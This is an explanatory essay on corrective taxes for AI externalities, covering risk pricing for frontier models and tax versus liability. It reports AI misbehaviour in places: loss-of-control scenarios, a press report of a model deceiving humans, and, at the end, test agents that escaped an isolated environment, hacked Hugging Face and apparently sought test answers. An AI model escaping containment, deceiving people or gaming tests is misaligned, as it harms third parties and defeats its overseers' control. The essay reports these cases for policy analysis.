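# Corrective taxes on AI risk and other external costs of AI

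## What a corrective tax is and which costs of AI it could price

A corrective tax charges a firm or person for harm that their activity does to third parties, so that they take the harm into account when deciding how much of the activity to do. Carbon taxes are the textbook case, and tobacco taxes work partly the same way. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after the English economist Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). The harm is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and isn't reflected in its price. Pigou wrote about factory smoke, though he never used the word "externality", as Faivre and Cen point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from Carnegie Mellon University.

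Until recently, the debate about taxing AI was mostly about "robot taxes" on automated factories, but it is now much broader. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centers, chips, data, AI products and layoffs, many of which lawmakers have already proposed or enacted. Only some of these taxes are corrective, and identifying them requires a little standard economics.

### How the tax works

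Suppose an AI firm runs its own data center on gas generators. Each block of computing costs the firm $40, which is the private cost. The exhaust from each block also does $20 of damage to the health of people living nearby. This $20 is the marginal external cost, the harm to outsiders from one more unit of the activity. The social cost of a block is the sum of the two, $60. The first block is worth $99 to the firm, the second $98, and each later block $1 less than the one before.

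Without a tax, the firm runs 60 blocks, because the 60th is worth exactly the $40 it costs the firm. But every block after the 40th is worth less than the $60 it costs society. The loss rises from $1 on the 41st block to $20 on the 60th, for a total of $210. A tax of $20 per block raises the firm's cost to $60, so it stops at 40 blocks and the $210 loss disappears.

The remaining 40 blocks still do $800 of damage, because an efficient tax stops only the part of the activity that is not worth the harm. The neighbors are compensated only if the government gives them the $800 of revenue. The tax is attractive because the government needs to know only the $20 of damage per block, not what computing is worth to the firm. If it guesses $10 instead, the firm runs 50 blocks and part of the loss remains. With AI, finding the number that corresponds to the $20 is often the hard part.

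Ronald Coase, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), replied to Pigou that the parties might reach the same result by bargaining. Suppose one landlord owns all the houses downwind. If the law gives the landlord a right to clean air, the firm has to buy permission at $20 a block, and it will do so for 40 blocks. If the law lets the firm pollute, the landlord can pay it to give up blocks 41 to 60, each of which earns the firm less than $20. Output is 40 blocks either way, and only the direction of payment differs. Coase also pointed out that the harm depends on both parties. If the residents can avoid the damage with air filters costing $5 a block, the true external cost is $5, and a $20 tax is too high.

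All this depends on bargaining being easy, as Coase stressed. A town and the operator of a single data center may well manage it, but a developer whose model endangers everyone alive and people not yet born can't bargain with them all. So the reply has some force against taxes on local burdens and almost none against a tax on catastrophic risk.

### When a higher price is not a market failure

Some effects on outsiders work only through prices or wages. Economists call these pecuniary externalities, and when markets work well they are not inefficient by themselves. If a new data center pushes up rents in a town, landlords receive every extra dollar that tenants pay. If AI pushes the fee for a translation from $100 to $60, the translator loses $40 and the client gains $40. Smoke is different because the harm to neighbors' lungs is not matched by a gain to anyone else. The translator's loss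 may be severe, and the public may have good reason to help on grounds of fairness, but the loss does not show that there is too much machine translation.

The qualification about markets working well matters a lot. For example, nobody can buy insurance against the collapse of their occupation, and existing taxes and regulated tariffs can make prices differ from costs.

Rising electricity bills can combine both kinds of effect. Faivre and Cen treat higher power and water bills near data centers as strongly suggestive of an externality, but part of what they describe is simply higher demand raising prices. A more serious problem arises when utilities build capacity for data centers and demand falls short of the forecast. Regulators may then let the utilities recover the cost from all their customers, including households. In that case the data centers cause a cost that they do not pay, which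 a corrective tax or a better tariff could properly target.

### Base, rate, payer and incidence

The tax base is what the government measures and taxes. The rate is the charge per unit of the base, or a percentage of its value. The legal payer is whoever the law makes liable. In the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the base is electricity, the rate is 1 cent per kilowatt-hour and the legal payer is the data center.

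The choice of base determines what the payer has a reason to change. If the firm with the gas generators in the earlier example could fit a filter that stops all the exhaust for $5 a block, a tax on exhaust would lead it to fit the filter and run 55 clean blocks. A tax on computing would give it no reason to fit one, so it would run 40 dirty blocks. This is why Faivre and Cen's rule is that the base of a corrective tax should be as close as possible to the harm and should be something the payer can reduce. For AI, the available bases are often stand-ins for the harm, such as the computation used to train a model, or tokens, the word fragments in which companies meter and bill AI use. Token counts aren't consistent across companies either. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) note in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* that each company defines its own tokens, so the same prompt can produce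 different counts on different models.

The incidence of a tax describes who ends up poorer once prices and wages have adjusted. If the firm sold its computing in a competitive market at a steady $40, a $20 tax would raise the price to $60 and customers would bear all of it, regardless of who paid the government. If production costs rose with output, the firm would bear part of the tax. People often object that AI companies would pass a tax on to their customers. This is a good objection to a tax meant to redistribute, but in a corrective tax, as Faivre and Cen observe, the higher price is part of the mechanism because it leads customers to use less.

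### Sorting the costs of AI

A harm suits a corrective tax if it is an externality and someone can measure the activity that causes it and put a defensible value on the harm. The harms people usually attribute to AI meet these conditions to varying degrees.

| Alleged cost | Is it an externality? | Can it be metered? | Can it be valued? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (mass-casualty misuse, loss of control over AI systems) | Yes. Nearly everyone exposed is outside the transaction. | Only through stand-ins such as training computation. | Only with contested guesses about probability and loss. |
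| Job loss | Mostly a wage effect. Lost tax revenue and added public spending do fall on outsiders. | Poorly. Layoffs have many causes, and jobs that never open leave no record. | In part. Wages and benefits are known sums; the wider effects are not. |
| Data center burdens | Yes for emissions and for grid costs that others pay. No for higher prices alone. | Yes, in kilowatt-hours and gallons, though separating AI from other computing is harder. | Fairly well, but the harm per unit varies from place to place. |
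| Polluted information | Yes. Readers, platforms and institutions bear the cost of checking. | Volume, yes. Falsehood, no. | Poorly. The harm is diffuse and hard to trace. |
| Privacy loss | Often. Training data includes people who never dealt with the firm. | Breaches, sometimes. Quiet inference about a person, hardly. | Poorly, and perhaps not at all in principle. |
| Discrimination | Often. A rejected job applicant did not buy the hiring software. | Only statistically, over many decisions. | Courts award sums, but a price in advance is another matter. |

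Catastrophic risk is the clearest externality among AI's costs, but it is hard to price. Faivre and Cen argue that it imposes costs even if no catastrophe ever happens, through fear and society's response to fear, though it would count as an externality without that argument. With invented numbers, a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss is an expected cost of $1 billion today, and no price reflects it. For a real tax, both the probability and the size of the loss would be hard to defend. Faivre and Cen suggest windfall-profit taxes on the companies behind very large models, partly because size thresholds are easy to dodge. They concede that these taxes would not price any particular harm at the margin, which is a serious weakness because a careful developer with large profits would pay more than a reckless one that was losing money.

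Utilities already meter data centers' water use, but the right tax rate is hard to set because using a gallon does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one. A single national rate would be too high in some places and too low in others. Job loss is hard to count. Wamhoff and colleagues give the example of a law firm that adopts AI tools and hires fewer associates and paralegals without laying anyone off.

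On privacy and discrimination, Faivre and Cen doubt that better measurement would help. They argue that a price implies some amount of violation is acceptable if the firm pays, so firms will weigh violations like any other expense. They also argue that the victim's loss can so far exceed any feasible payment that the tax trivializes it. Courts often put money on such harms too, but they award damages after finding that the firm did wrong, whereas a firm that has paid its tax has done everything the law requires.

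This objection could apply more widely. Faivre and Cen themselves list unsafe AI development among the irreversible harms where firms might treat a tax as a moral license. But governments tax pollution that shortens some lives without thereby permitting murder. A tax makes sense for the risk that remains from activity society has decided to allow, but it is a poor tool for conduct society wants to stop.

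### Correcting, raising money, redistributing

A tax can also aim to raise revenue or redistribute income, and those aims call for different rates and often different bases. In the data center example, the corrective rate of $20 raised $800. A rate of $30 would raise the most revenue, $900, but would shut off computing worth more than its full social cost. At $60 the activity stops and revenue is zero. *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written by Gordon and Patel for the Tax Policy Center, explains that a tax that sharply cuts AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. It also notes that a tax on a true windfall leaves the underlying investment intact. Such a tax is therefore suited to raising revenue but not to changing behavior.

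The American proposals of 2026 mix these aims. Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, wants a tax "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program". Under the bill that followed, the tax rate would rise with unemployment, even in recessions that AI did not cause (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a data center energy tax to offset household power bills and spread the gains from AI, Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. Senator Ron Wyden's staff, in a white paper for the Senate Finance Committee (2026), presented a data center excise as a source of revenue and assured readers that it would not end data center development. Senator Bernie Sanders would take half the stock of the largest AI companies in a one-time transfer, according to his office's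 *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. That would redistribute wealth and give the public votes it could use to slow the companies down, but it would not put a price on future training runs.

### Why American lawmakers reach for taxes

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but a tax bill can pass with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, a special procedure for fiscal legislation. Faivre and Cen count this among the main practical advantages of taxing AI over regulating it. Democrats won the Senate 56 to 44 in the 2026 midterms, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), which is enough for reconciliation but short of 60. Wyden will chair the Finance Committee, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026).

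To use this route, both chambers must first adopt a budget resolution that calls for the bill, and the president can veto the result. Under the Byrd rule, senators can strike a provision whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other purposes, unless 60 of them vote to keep it. A charge on computation could plausibly survive, but a requirement to test models before release almost certainly could not. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to design a charge that raises revenue even when they mainly want to change behavior, because a charge that stopped an activity, and so raised almost nothing, would be more open to challenge.

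### The order of decisions

Faivre and Cen start with the objective of the tax and move on to the base, the payer, the legal form, the rate, the exemptions and the use of the money. For a tax whose objective is correction, some questions come before the base:

1. Name the harm and the outsiders who bear it. If the loss runs only through prices or wages, look for a further market failure before going on.
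2. Estimate the harm from one more unit of the activity, even if only as a range.
3. Ask whether liability, insurance, licensing or a cap would do the job better.
4. Choose a base that tracks the harm and that an auditor can check. If there is none, go back to the previous question.
5. Choose the legal payer, preferably someone who can reduce the harm, and work out who will really bear the cost.
6. Set the rate. It has to wait for the base, because the same harm gives one figure per kilowatt-hour and quite another per token.
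7. Settle the thresholds and exemptions, and the treatment of activity that moves abroad.
8. Decide where the money goes. The incentive to cut the harm comes from the rate, so the revenue can go to the victims, to oversight or to the general budget, as long as payments back to the firms do not cancel the charge.

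## Estimating the external cost of a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest current level of capability. The hardest number to estimate for such a model is how much it adds to the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody knows that number to within a factor of a thousand.

### The calculation

The expected external cost of a model takes five steps:

1. List the ways in which the model could contribute to a catastrophe. A terrorist group might use it to make a pathogen, for example, or AI agents running on it might escape the developer's control.
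2. For each scenario, estimate the added probability, which is the chance of the disaster if the developer goes ahead minus the chance if it does not.
3. Put a dollar value on the loss.
4. Subtract the part of the loss that the developer would bear itself.
5. Multiply each added probability by the loss that remains, and sum over the scenarios.

A hypothetical developer plans to spend $2 billion on a training run of 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps the industry counts to measure training computation. The example considers only one scenario, a catastrophe that would cost outsiders $10 trillion.

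| Added probability | Expected external cost | Share of the $2 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | 500% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | 5% |
| 1 in 10 million | $1 million | 0.05% |

In the top row, the training run benefits society on net only if it is worth more than $12 billion. In the bottom row, the tax would barely cover the cost of calculating it. No feasible test can directly determine which row is correct, because even a harm with a 1-in-1,000 chance per run would usually not occur in hundreds of runs.

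These figures compare doing the whole run with not doing it. The developer also decides how large the run will be and how much care to take, and those choices affect the external cost. If $10 million of extra testing would halve a 1-in-100,000 risk, it would save outsiders an expected $50 million, and an ideal tax would make the testing financially worthwhile for the developer.

### Valuing lives

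The $10 trillion in the example could stand for a million deaths at $10 million each. The $10 million is a value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay to remove a small risk of death, not on what a person would accept in return for certain death. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of death and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists infer such sums mainly from surveys and from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs.

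Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies to AI the value that U.S. agencies place on a life, about $10 million or more. At $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. But that payment protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life, and Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate if the danger is 10 to 20 years away.

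How much a country should actually spend also depends on what the spending achieves. In Jones's model, a representative person divides income between consumption and efforts to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. The best division satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, δ is the risk and V is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. The effectiveness term η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Consumption per person is about $56,000, so a $10 million life gives a V of about 180. With a risk of 1% and a cautious η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so spending should be about 1.8% of GDP.

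In the full model, the effectiveness of spending varies with the amount spent. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% extinction risk over ten years, of which spending can remove at most half, and gives no weight to future generations. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which still leaves a risk of 0.67%. The share falls to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and to 8.3% if the value of life is $5 million. It rises to 29.5% if the model gives weight to future people equal in number to the present population.

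Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges, including an initial risk from zero to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the runs. Those runs mostly combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it. At the baseline settings, cutting the initial risk from 1% to 0.1% reduces optimal spending to zero.

The value of a statistical life is most reliable for small risks. People can't pay more than they have, so the amount they would pay to avoid a risk need not rise in proportion to its size. This matters for Jones's 1% risk, but much less for a model that adds a risk of 1 in 100,000.

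A government also has to decide whose deaths to count. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If the million deaths were spread evenly across the world's population and the US government counted only its own citizens, the $100 million in the example would shrink to about $4 million.

### From all of AI to one model

Jones's figures can't be used directly as a tax on one model, because they cover the entire risk from all AI, including systems that nobody has built yet. At $100,000 each, some 340 million Americans would pay $34 trillion to remove a 1% risk. The hypothetical run, at 1 in 100,000, adds a thousandth as much risk. Dividing the $34 trillion by the number of models wouldn't work either, because most models add almost no risk and a few may add a great deal.

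Jones's spending shares are estimates of how much to invest in making advanced AI safer, assuming that developers will build it. A tax authority needs to estimate the harm from training another model. If safety research achieved nothing, the best amount to spend on it would be zero, but training another dangerous model would do just as much harm, and a tax could still reduce that harm by making some training runs unprofitable. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research, but does not work out an answer.

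### How analysts produce the numbers

The most developed attempt at the added probability borrows from nuclear and financial risk assessment. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat risk as the frequency of attempts times the probability that an attempt succeeds times the harm if it does. They work in six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
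2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk from attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Pick indicators of what AI adds, such as scores on a hacking benchmark.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a distribution of losses.

The method was developed on cyberattacks. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 1% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 1.5%, the expected loss rises to $150 million. The $100 million difference is the uplift from AI, and it is much closer to an external cost than a benchmark score is.

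The estimate still covers more than the cost of one model, because its baseline is an attacker with little or no AI. The uplift therefore includes everything attackers could already do with older models. For a tax on a new model, the baseline should be an attacker with the tools already available.

The experts give a range for each quantity, so the result reflects their uncertainty. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on realized harm to check such models against. They also do not claim that the method suits diffuse harms such as labor market disruption. Estimates for cybercrime can at least start from a record of past attacks, but there is no comparable record for loss of control over AI systems, so those estimates have to rely mostly on the experts' judgment.

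Any such list of scenarios can omit the one that matters. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group keep writing detailed catastrophe scenarios while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. An agency would publish the results and commission more. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI chemistry model to obtain a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars that 5,000 people ride. If a tenth of them died, the deaths alone would cost $5 billion, at $10 million each.

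Their precedent is an exercise under the U.S. Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in which insurers estimated their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. It is good evidence that underwriters can estimate the losses from a disaster that has never happened if it is described in enough detail. It is weaker evidence that they can estimate the probability of one, because the insurers were asked mainly about losses, not the chance of a bomb. For AI, too, the probability is harder to estimate than the losses.

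For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, but only 12 were concrete enough to price. The losses in those 12 run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, with human extinction at the top. For half of the 12, they borrowed an existing estimate of a similar disaster, and for the rest they made rough calculations of their own. They give no likelihoods. The other 28 scenarios would also cause harm but were too vague to price, so a tax based only on the 12 would in effect value that harm at zero.

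The estimated cost of extinction depends heavily on the method used. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all Americans would cost about $3.4 quadrillion, six times the $550 trillion that Stix and colleagues use for all of humanity. The $10 trillion in the invented example is well within their range.

### What informed people believe

Estimates of the total risk from AI are high and vary widely. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, published by Grace and colleagues in 2024, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the mean was above 10%. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the U.S. government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, says he thinks that developing AI as fast and as easily as possible would make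 an AI takeover "something like a coin flip". He expects the actual risk to be lower but still exceptionally high, and adds that no quantitative model or comparable set of past events supports any such number.

Neither estimate gives the probability added by a particular model. Developers' own risk assessments come closer, but they describe risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses terms such as "low" and "very unlikely". According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese press report, the company raised its rating for misalignment, meaning AI behavior that goes against what people intend, from "very low" to "low" between February and August 2026. A tax authority would have to guess what change in probability that represents.

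Outside evaluators have not been able to narrow down the risk much. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

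METR's reviews of another danger, AI that automates AI research, support the same conclusion. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating in the February report. In November, with much more access to company data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

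So a developer and its reviewers can agree that the risk is "low" and still leave the tax almost undetermined. Many people would call both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million low, but in the invented example those probabilities imply $10 billion and $1 million. An assessment that relies on a model's limited capability also goes out of date with the next, more capable model. Any tax rate based on it would need frequent revision, and the developer and the regulator may well disagree about each revision.

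### What to subtract

Step 4 makes only a small allowance for the developers' own risk of dying in the catastrophe, which people sometimes cite as a reason not to tax them. Suppose the disaster were certain to kill the chief executive. Using the $10 million figure, avoiding a 1-in-100,000 chance of death is worth $100 to that person. A very rich executive might pay a hundred times as much, or $10,000, but the expected loss to everyone else is $100 million. Shareholders would lose money too, but even if a $500 billion company lost all its value, outsiders would lose 20 times as much.

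A more serious objection is that the same model might also have benefits, such as speeding up vaccine research and lowering the risk from natural pandemics. If it adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of one $10 trillion disaster and removes a 1-in-200,000 chance of another disaster of the same size, its net expected cost is $50 million rather than $100 million. Jones summarizes earlier work in which fairly large risks from AI could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality.

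Benefits that customers pay for don't belong in this sum, because they are already part of the developer's revenue. The protection that a vaccine gives to people who never took it does count, but it is usually better to reward such a benefit separately. A discount on the risk tax for every developer would weaken the incentive to be careful, and it would also apply to models that don't help vaccine research. The case for subtracting benefits from costs is strongest when the benefit and the danger come from the same capability and no one can encourage the first without the second.

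Another firm might have built the model anyway. If a rival would have released an equally dangerous model a month later, stopping this one would delay the danger by only a month. But if two firms are each about to release a model that would enable the same attack, stopping only one would not prevent it. Each firm can then truthfully put its own added risk at zero, even though stopping both would remove the danger. A tax applies to both firms at once, so the government should compare a world in which both face the tax with one in which neither does.

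That reply fails if the tax doesn't cover the rival, because taxing the domestic firm may then shift the risk abroad without reducing it. Rivalry can also raise the estimate, since a new model may lead competitors to rush and take less care. The effect of a race on the right tax rate depends on how the firms respond to one another.

### Fat tails

The invented example has a catastrophe of only one size, but a real estimate has to cover worse ones. Suppose that a loss ten times as large is always one-tenth as likely. Then there is a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 trillion, a 1-in-a-million chance of losing $100 trillion, and so on. Each larger loss adds another $100 million to the expected cost, so the sum grows without limit.

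Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Martin Weitzman applied the idea to climate policy in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that scientists have too little data about extreme warming to rule out disastrous outcomes firmly enough for the expected loss to be finite. There is even less data about AI catastrophes. Carpenter and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the average loss from a catastrophe is finite. This assumption makes underwriting easier, but whether it is true is the point in dispute.

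The total depends on how fast the probabilities fall as losses grow. If each tenfold larger loss is 20 times less likely, each line adds half as much as the one before, and the total never exceeds $200 million. If it is only five times less likely, each line adds twice as much as the one before. Because there have been no AI catastrophes, nobody can tell from observation whether the true figure is closer to five or 20.

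The expected cost is finite because there are only so many people and so much wealth to lose, but its size depends largely on where the ceiling on losses is set. In the case where each larger loss is five times less likely, a ceiling of $1 quadrillion gives an expected cost of $700 million. A ceiling of $100 quadrillion gives $3.1 billion, more than half of which comes from the largest loss. Counting future generations would raise the ceiling further.

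Fat tails make a precise tax rate hard to defend, but they don't show that the right rate is infinite. An infinite rate would be a ban, and choosing a ban would require comparing the worst outcomes if the model exists with the worst outcomes if it doesn't, including diseases and wars that AI might have helped to prevent.

### Choosing a target instead

In *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (1971), William Baumol and Wallace Oates proposed a way to set a pollution charge without knowing the damages. The government chooses an acceptable water quality standard, such as a minimum amount of oxygen in a river, and sets a charge on discharges. It then measures the oxygen and raises or lowers the charge until the river meets the standard. Firms that can cut their discharges cheaply cut the most, so the charge achieves the standard at the lowest total cost, but the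 procedure doesn't show whether the standard is right.

Suppose the government decides that frontier developers should together use no more than 5 × 10^27 FLOP a year for training, enough for five runs like the hypothetical one. It starts with a tax of $100 million per run, and developers carry out eight runs. When it raises the tax to $300 million, they carry out six. At $450 million they carry out five, so the government keeps that rate. Officials have found a rate without estimating the chance or the cost of a catastrophe, though their choice of five runs implicitly reflects their view of both.

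The weak point of this approach is that the quantity measured may not track the risk. Oxygen in a river is close to what people care about, but counting training runs could mislead, since five reckless runs could be more dangerous than eight careful ones. Aviation regulators set targets for risk itself. Murray and colleagues note that the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support a claim to meet that target with long experience of parts and systems, which AI developers do not have. For now, a target for AI would have to be something auditors can observe, such as how often a developer's agents break out of their test environments. Auditors would need to search for breakouts themselves, because a tax on reported breakouts would give developers a reason to look less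 hard for them.

Adjusting the rate by trial and error also assumes that the errors are survivable. A river can usually recover from a year in which the pollution charge was too low. If a catastrophe is possible in the first year of an AI tax, it is safer to start with a high rate and lower it as evidence comes in, even though this would prevent some harmless training runs.

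## Charging before the harm or after it: tax, liability and insurance

Under strict liability, a court can make a developer pay for the harm it causes even if the developer was careful. This liability is ex post, so the state only has to measure the damage after it happens, and nobody has to estimate the risk in advance. A corrective tax on risk is ex ante, which means the developer pays before any harm occurs.

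If developers always paid damages in full, a corrective tax and liability would give them the same incentive. In the middle case of the hypothetical training run, with a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the tax would be $100 million. A developer certain to pay the full $10 trillion after a catastrophe would also pay $100 million on average. Either way, it would go ahead only if the model were worth at least $2.1 billion.

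### What the state needs to know

The tax authority, unlike the court, has to come up with the $100 million figure. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the consequences in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2010). In his model, the tax depends only on how much of an activity a firm does, such as how much oil it ships, because officials can't observe everything that makes one shipment more dangerous than another. The best such tax equals the average harm per unit of activity.

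Suppose two developers plan runs of the same size. One isolates its AI agents well, and its run has an expected harm of $10 million. The other is careless, and its run has an expected harm of $190 million. A tax on computation set at the average harm would charge each developer $100 million. The careful developer might cancel a worthwhile run, while the careless one would pay about half of what it should. Neither could lower its tax by taking more care. Full liability would charge each developer for its own risk and reward every precaution, including ones no official had thought of.

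Liability loses this advantage if victims often fail to sue. In Shavell's model, it beats the tax only when the probability of a suit is above some threshold. Shavell conjectures that taxes are better for air pollution, where a ton does similar harm whoever emits it and victims can rarely prove the source, and that liability is better for most accidents, such as oil spills. Catastrophic AI risk has features of both. Precautions matter at least as much as they do on an oil tanker, but collecting damages could be even harder than it is for air pollution.

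Liability also shifts the problem of estimating the risk to the developer without solving it. A developer that sincerely believes the risk is 1 in 10 million will act as if it expected to pay $1 million, and no court will correct that estimate until after the catastrophe.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) named four considerations for choosing between liability and safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Like regulation, a tax acts before the harm, so the same considerations apply to it.

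Two of the four considerations favor liability for AI, but only weakly. Developers know more about their own models than an agency does, although METR's reviews suggest that nobody knows much about the worst risks. Lawsuits cost money only when something has gone wrong, whereas a tax authority has to assess every large training run. But with only a few frontier developers to assess, that saving is small compared with the harm at stake. The other two, ability to pay and the chance of a suit, count heavily against relying on liability alone.

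### Developers that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it might owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can't lose more than $30,000, so they treat the accident as if it would do only $30,000 of harm.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical run has $800 billion of assets. Its expected payment is $800 billion divided by 100,000, or $8 million, which is only 8% of the expected harm. It could lower this further by putting the run in a subsidiary with $1 billion of assets. If courts held only the subsidiary liable, the expected payment would be $10,000. One of Shavell's remedies is to make parent companies liable too, but that would only bring the expected payment back to $8 million.

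The shortfall also reduces how much care the developer takes. In the earlier example, $10 million of extra testing would halve the risk and save outsiders an expected $50 million. With the shortfall, the testing would save the developer only $4 million in expected damages, so the developer skips it.

A negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it failed to take due care, can do better. If the tests cost $6 million and courts counted them as due care, doing them would free the developer from the entire $8 million, so it would do them, which it would not under strict liability. Shavell proves that negligence can induce proper care even from some firms that couldn't pay for all the harm. But a developer that has done the tests pays nothing for the remaining $50 million of expected harm, so it may carry out too many runs. Victims also have to prove carelessness. *Tort Law Can Play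 an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an essay by the law professor Gabriel Weil, counts this requirement as one of the two main weaknesses of current U.S. law.

If damages would already bankrupt a company, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Weil makes this point in Noema magazine, with the example of an AI system that kills a million people. An upfront tax largely avoids the problem, because a developer that could never pay $10 trillion in damages can easily pay $100 million in tax. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have proved that such taxes still work under limited liability.

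### Harm that never reaches a court

Even a developer that can afford the damages pays nothing if nobody can prove that its model caused the harm. After an attack with a new pathogen, investigators might never learn which AI model helped the attackers, or whether any did. If the victims had a one-in-four chance of proving that the developer's model caused the harm, its expected payment would fall from $8 million to $2 million.

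Misuse also raises the question of whether a developer should pay for somebody else's crime. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). That claim concerns activity on the company's own service. It would be harder to blame a developer for what a terrorist did with a downloaded copy of a model, because the developer could not have seen it.

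After human extinction there would be no court and no plaintiff, so the threat of damages gives no incentive to prevent it. Liability also leaves a gap when companies compete. If one company's new model leads its rivals to hurry, some of the resulting danger is due to the first company, but Weil accepts in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that making that company pay for it would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

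### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using smaller accidents to collect damages that developers couldn't pay after a catastrophe. If a model did harm that its developer could pay for, and the accident showed that something far worse could have happened, the court would add punitive damages for the worse outcome. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes how Weil would combine this with strict liability and with compulsory insurance, whose required coverage would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

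In the hypothetical run, ordinary damages leave $92 million of expected harm unpaid. Suppose the run also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a smaller, revealing accident. A punitive award of $92 billion after such an accident would cover the shortfall, since a thousandth of $92 billion is $92 million. But if the chance is only 1 in 10,000, the award has to be $920 billion, which is more than the developer has. With these numbers, punitive damages can cover the whole shortfall only if the chance of a revealing accident is at least about 1 in 8,700.

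An incident in July 2026, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", came close to what Weil has in mind. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it believed was isolated, but AI agents running on the models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between July 9 and 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, and concluded that the agents were probably looking for the answers to the test. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets.

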